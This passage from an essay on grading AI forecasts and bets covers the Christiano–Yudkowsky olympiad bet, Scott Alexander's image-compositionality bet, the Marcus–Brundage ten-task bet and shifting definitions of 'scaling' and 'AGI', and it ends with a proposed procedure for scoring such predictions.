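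Marcus also predicted "Modest lasting corporate adoption". Habryka defined the opposite as adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history. He thought it had been among the fastest, and a US Chamber of Commerce survey found that the share of firms using AI was growing by 73% a year. Marcus answered that many companies had tried AI, but a trial isn't adoption. Nobody could have known at the end of 2024 how much of the use would last, so this prediction couldn't be scored then either.

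Habryka's statement of the opposite also left out a wide middle range, in which adoption is substantial but breaks no records. The inversion test is fair only if the opposite covers every outcome the prediction rules out.

Marcus's most precise prediction was that there would be seven to ten models at GPT-4's level. Habryka counted more than 20, from over ten companies, using training computation as a rough guide. Marcus objected that there had been only about two such models when he made the prediction and that his number had surprised people. He was right that the number would grow, but his upper limit of ten was too low.

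### An unclear deadline

The olympiad bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky had two possible deadlines. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before one of the contests, the last of which was in July 2025. Yudkowsky spoke of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". In a comment on the prediction market for the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano acknowledges that he also mentioned the end of 2025 before they had worked out the details.

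If a model had first solved enough of the July problems in November, Christiano would have won the bet under his wording but lost it under Yudkowsky's. Christiano wrote that in that case "we just weren't predicting the same event". He would have given a probability of about 10% instead of 8% if an AI had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out the conditions under which he would concede. The software and computers had to exist before the contest, and the company had to have chosen its settings. It couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. If the attempt came within a week of the contest, he would assume the company had followed these rules unless there were clear signs that it hadn't.

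Outsiders couldn't check exactly when OpenAI had finished its model, but the company announced its result within days, so Christiano's concession followed his own rules. The ambiguity hardly affects his Brier score, which would have been 0.81 instead of 0.85 if he had forecast 10%.

### Disputed judging

In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 image generators would master compositionality, the ability to put the parts of a description together correctly. One prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought a system would need a real internal world model to get such pictures right.

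The other four prompts described a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, a man looking at a cat in a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Each also specified a style, such as stained glass. The generator would make ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. The terms named Gwern Branwen, a leading defender of scaling, in advance to settle any disagreement.

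Alexander declared victory three months later in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen wouldn't generate pictures of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he judged that the pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball met the terms. Many readers objected. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked his staff to judge the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and left the bet open.

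| Pictures from | Image generator | Judge | Prompts passed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong user | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander | 5 |

The LessWrong user scored the pictures in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* and rejected only the library scene. Alexander judged Imagen 3 pictures from the same month and rejected the fox as well, because it had no lipstick.

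Forecasters also went wrong because of strict judging. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. Forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the pictures would be.

The bet ended without much argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. Branwen agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

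Alexander's original forecast did less well than his bet. He predicted that within a year or two OpenAI would release DALL-E 3, "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", and that it would solve all of these problems. DALL-E 3 came out in 2023 and passed two of the five prompts. GPT-4o passed them all, but it generates pictures by a different method from DALL-E 2. The bet allowed any image generator, so winning it doesn't show that greater size fixed the mistakes.

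### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to avoid such arguments by writing detailed terms. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarize it without making anything up.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
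3. Write biographies and obituaries of the length and quality found in the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction.
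8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.
10. Convert arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They later promised to donate these amounts whoever wins, so the outcome only determines who chooses where both donations go.

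At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. That forecast is almost two years old and predates the important results in mathematics.

The terms also count a task if AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no company has tried. They allow some tailoring, but not ten completely separate systems. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about task 10, the two men specified that the AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which build on results already in formal libraries.

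The published terms still don't name the judges, who have broad discretion and can take months to decide. They also leave blank how much extra reading the proofs in task 10 may require.

The bet is not yet due. By Marcus's count in September 2026, AI had solved essentially none of the tasks. AI has made some progress on games. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. But these games are decades old and people have written about them at length, while the bet requires new games and much faster learning.

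The outcome may depend on task 9, the Nobel task. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that AI needs eight successes, so it must manage at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. OpenAI's ten results from August could plausibly qualify for task 9, because the model found the arguments itself. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges might not count a theorem as a scientific discovery. The Riemann proof is more famous, but Alpöge guided Claude for months. Marcus and Brundage could still agree now on what counts, before either knows which answer would help him.

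### Old examples and new ones

In June 2022, Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten why he had agreed to bet with Vitor. He described a cycle in which a critic finds simple tasks that a new model fails and argues that they take true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and critics make the same argument about slightly harder tasks. Marcus replied that what matters is whether the general fault remains, not whether a model still fails on particular sentences. His co-author Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. It answered nine months, the time it takes for a new cow to be born.

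Alexander's complaint is fair if a critic has said that pattern-matching can't do a particular task. A pattern-matcher that does the task refutes that claim, and the critic can't rescue it by switching to another task. But, as Alexander accepted, fixing an example doesn't prove that a model is intelligent. He mentioned ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that would answer "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation as if the conversation had just begun. Programmers could easily fix that and still have a very stupid chatbot.

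Marcus's reply is fair if he described the general fault in advance and his new examples are no harder than the old ones. If they are harder, the model may fail them even if it has improved a great deal.

Marcus and Alexander had the same argument about pictures in 2025. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained its model on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It got the picture wrong four times in a row.

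That prompt is much harder than any of Alexander's, so GPT-4o's failure on it refutes "mastered" but doesn't show that the model had memorized the old prompts. Marcus also asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which is about as complicated as Alexander's prompts. GPT-4o drew it correctly, which suggests that it hadn't memorized them. Alexander found a limit too, when GPT-4o failed to draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. Image generators had most likely learned to combine a few unusual details but not many.

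Neither man measured how often GPT-4o failed on prompts of equal difficulty. Repeating old tests helps, and Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists a July 2025 rerun of his earlier tests of pictures with unusual objects and body parts. Writing a new set of prompts by the same method each year would help more.

### Revisions and evasions

People on both sides have changed their standards. LeCun, for example, made an exception for mathematics only after language models had become good at it. Changing a standard is legitimate if the person admits that the old claim failed and makes a new one that could also be proved wrong, but it is evasive if they reinterpret the old claim and still take credit for it.

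Defenders have broadened what they mean by "scaling". In June 2022 Alexander expected a larger version of basically the same model to fix DALL-E 2's mistakes. When he claimed victory that September, he wrote that "scale and normal progress" might be enough. "Normal progress" could include almost any new method, so the later claim was much safer. Calling reinforcement learning another kind of scaling would be a similar evasion for anyone who had predicted that bigger pretraining runs would be enough.

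By contrast, Todd used "scaling" broadly from the start. In March 2025 he named four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and agent software. He called agents "the next stage of scaling". He can therefore fairly count later gains from any of these as gains from scaling.

People also use "AGI" to mean different things. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the programmer Victor Taelin, who offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. He lost, but by that definition AGI may well have arrived in 2026. The definition was fine for his bet because he announced it in advance, but it would be misleading to use it to score someone else's forecast about machines that can do nearly all intellectual work.

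Leaving AGI undefined is worse. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its latest list of predictions with "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the report doesn't define AGI. This is surprising, because Benaich grades his own predictions fairly carefully. If a prediction has several conditions, he checks all of them. He counted only two of last year's ten predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. One prediction was that Donald Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and the Supreme Court would strike it down. The report marks it as partly correct because the order came but the ruling didn't. Nobody can grade "AGI 2027" this way, because it has no conditions to check.

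Forecasters can also move a prediction's date. Luu argues in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that the futurist Ray Kurzweil kept predicting extremely fast progress and that Zitron keeps predicting that progress will stop, each setting a later date after the last one fails. LeCun's repeated "within five years" predictions have the same problem. A new date is a legitimate revision only if the forecaster counts the old one as a miss. People often quote an accuracy of 86% for Kurzweil, but when Luu checked the same predictions, he got 7%.

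### Which predictions to count

A record also depends on which predictions someone chooses to score. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks the AI predictions it considers loudest. By September, only one of the five that were due had come true. Todd found that most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. Both findings can be true because the loudest predictions tend to be extreme, and four of the five were for fast progress by a definite date or something close to it.

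Repetition can distort a record as well, as it did in the dataset of Marcus's claims that davegoldblatt described.

### A procedure for scoring

Marcus ended his 2025 reply to Alexander with a new prediction that clear failures of compositionality would still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027. He based it on his view that language models are inherently limited. The prediction has a date but no threshold or judge. The two sides could make it scorable in five steps.

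1. **Name the system.** The test could cover any publicly available image generator built on a language model, including one that checks and redraws its own pictures, as long as no person edits the results. Marcus blames language models in particular, so the test should also include the best generator of another kind.
2. **Fix the deadline and the judge.** Use the best generators available on December 31, 2027. Choose three judges now, and don't tell them which system made which picture.
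3. **Test fresh variants.** Have someone outside the dispute write new prompts just before the test, with about as many objects and unusual details as Marcus's 2025 examples. Give some of them to human illustrators to find out how often people make mistakes.
4. **Try the inverted claim.** Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, so "easy" can mean at least six in an hour. The opposite is that a determined tester finds five or fewer. Marcus should agree in advance that this result would prove him wrong.
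5. **Count related claims once.** An extra arm, a missing wheel and lipstick on the wrong character are all failures of compositionality. If Marcus is right about them, he has made one correct prediction, not three.
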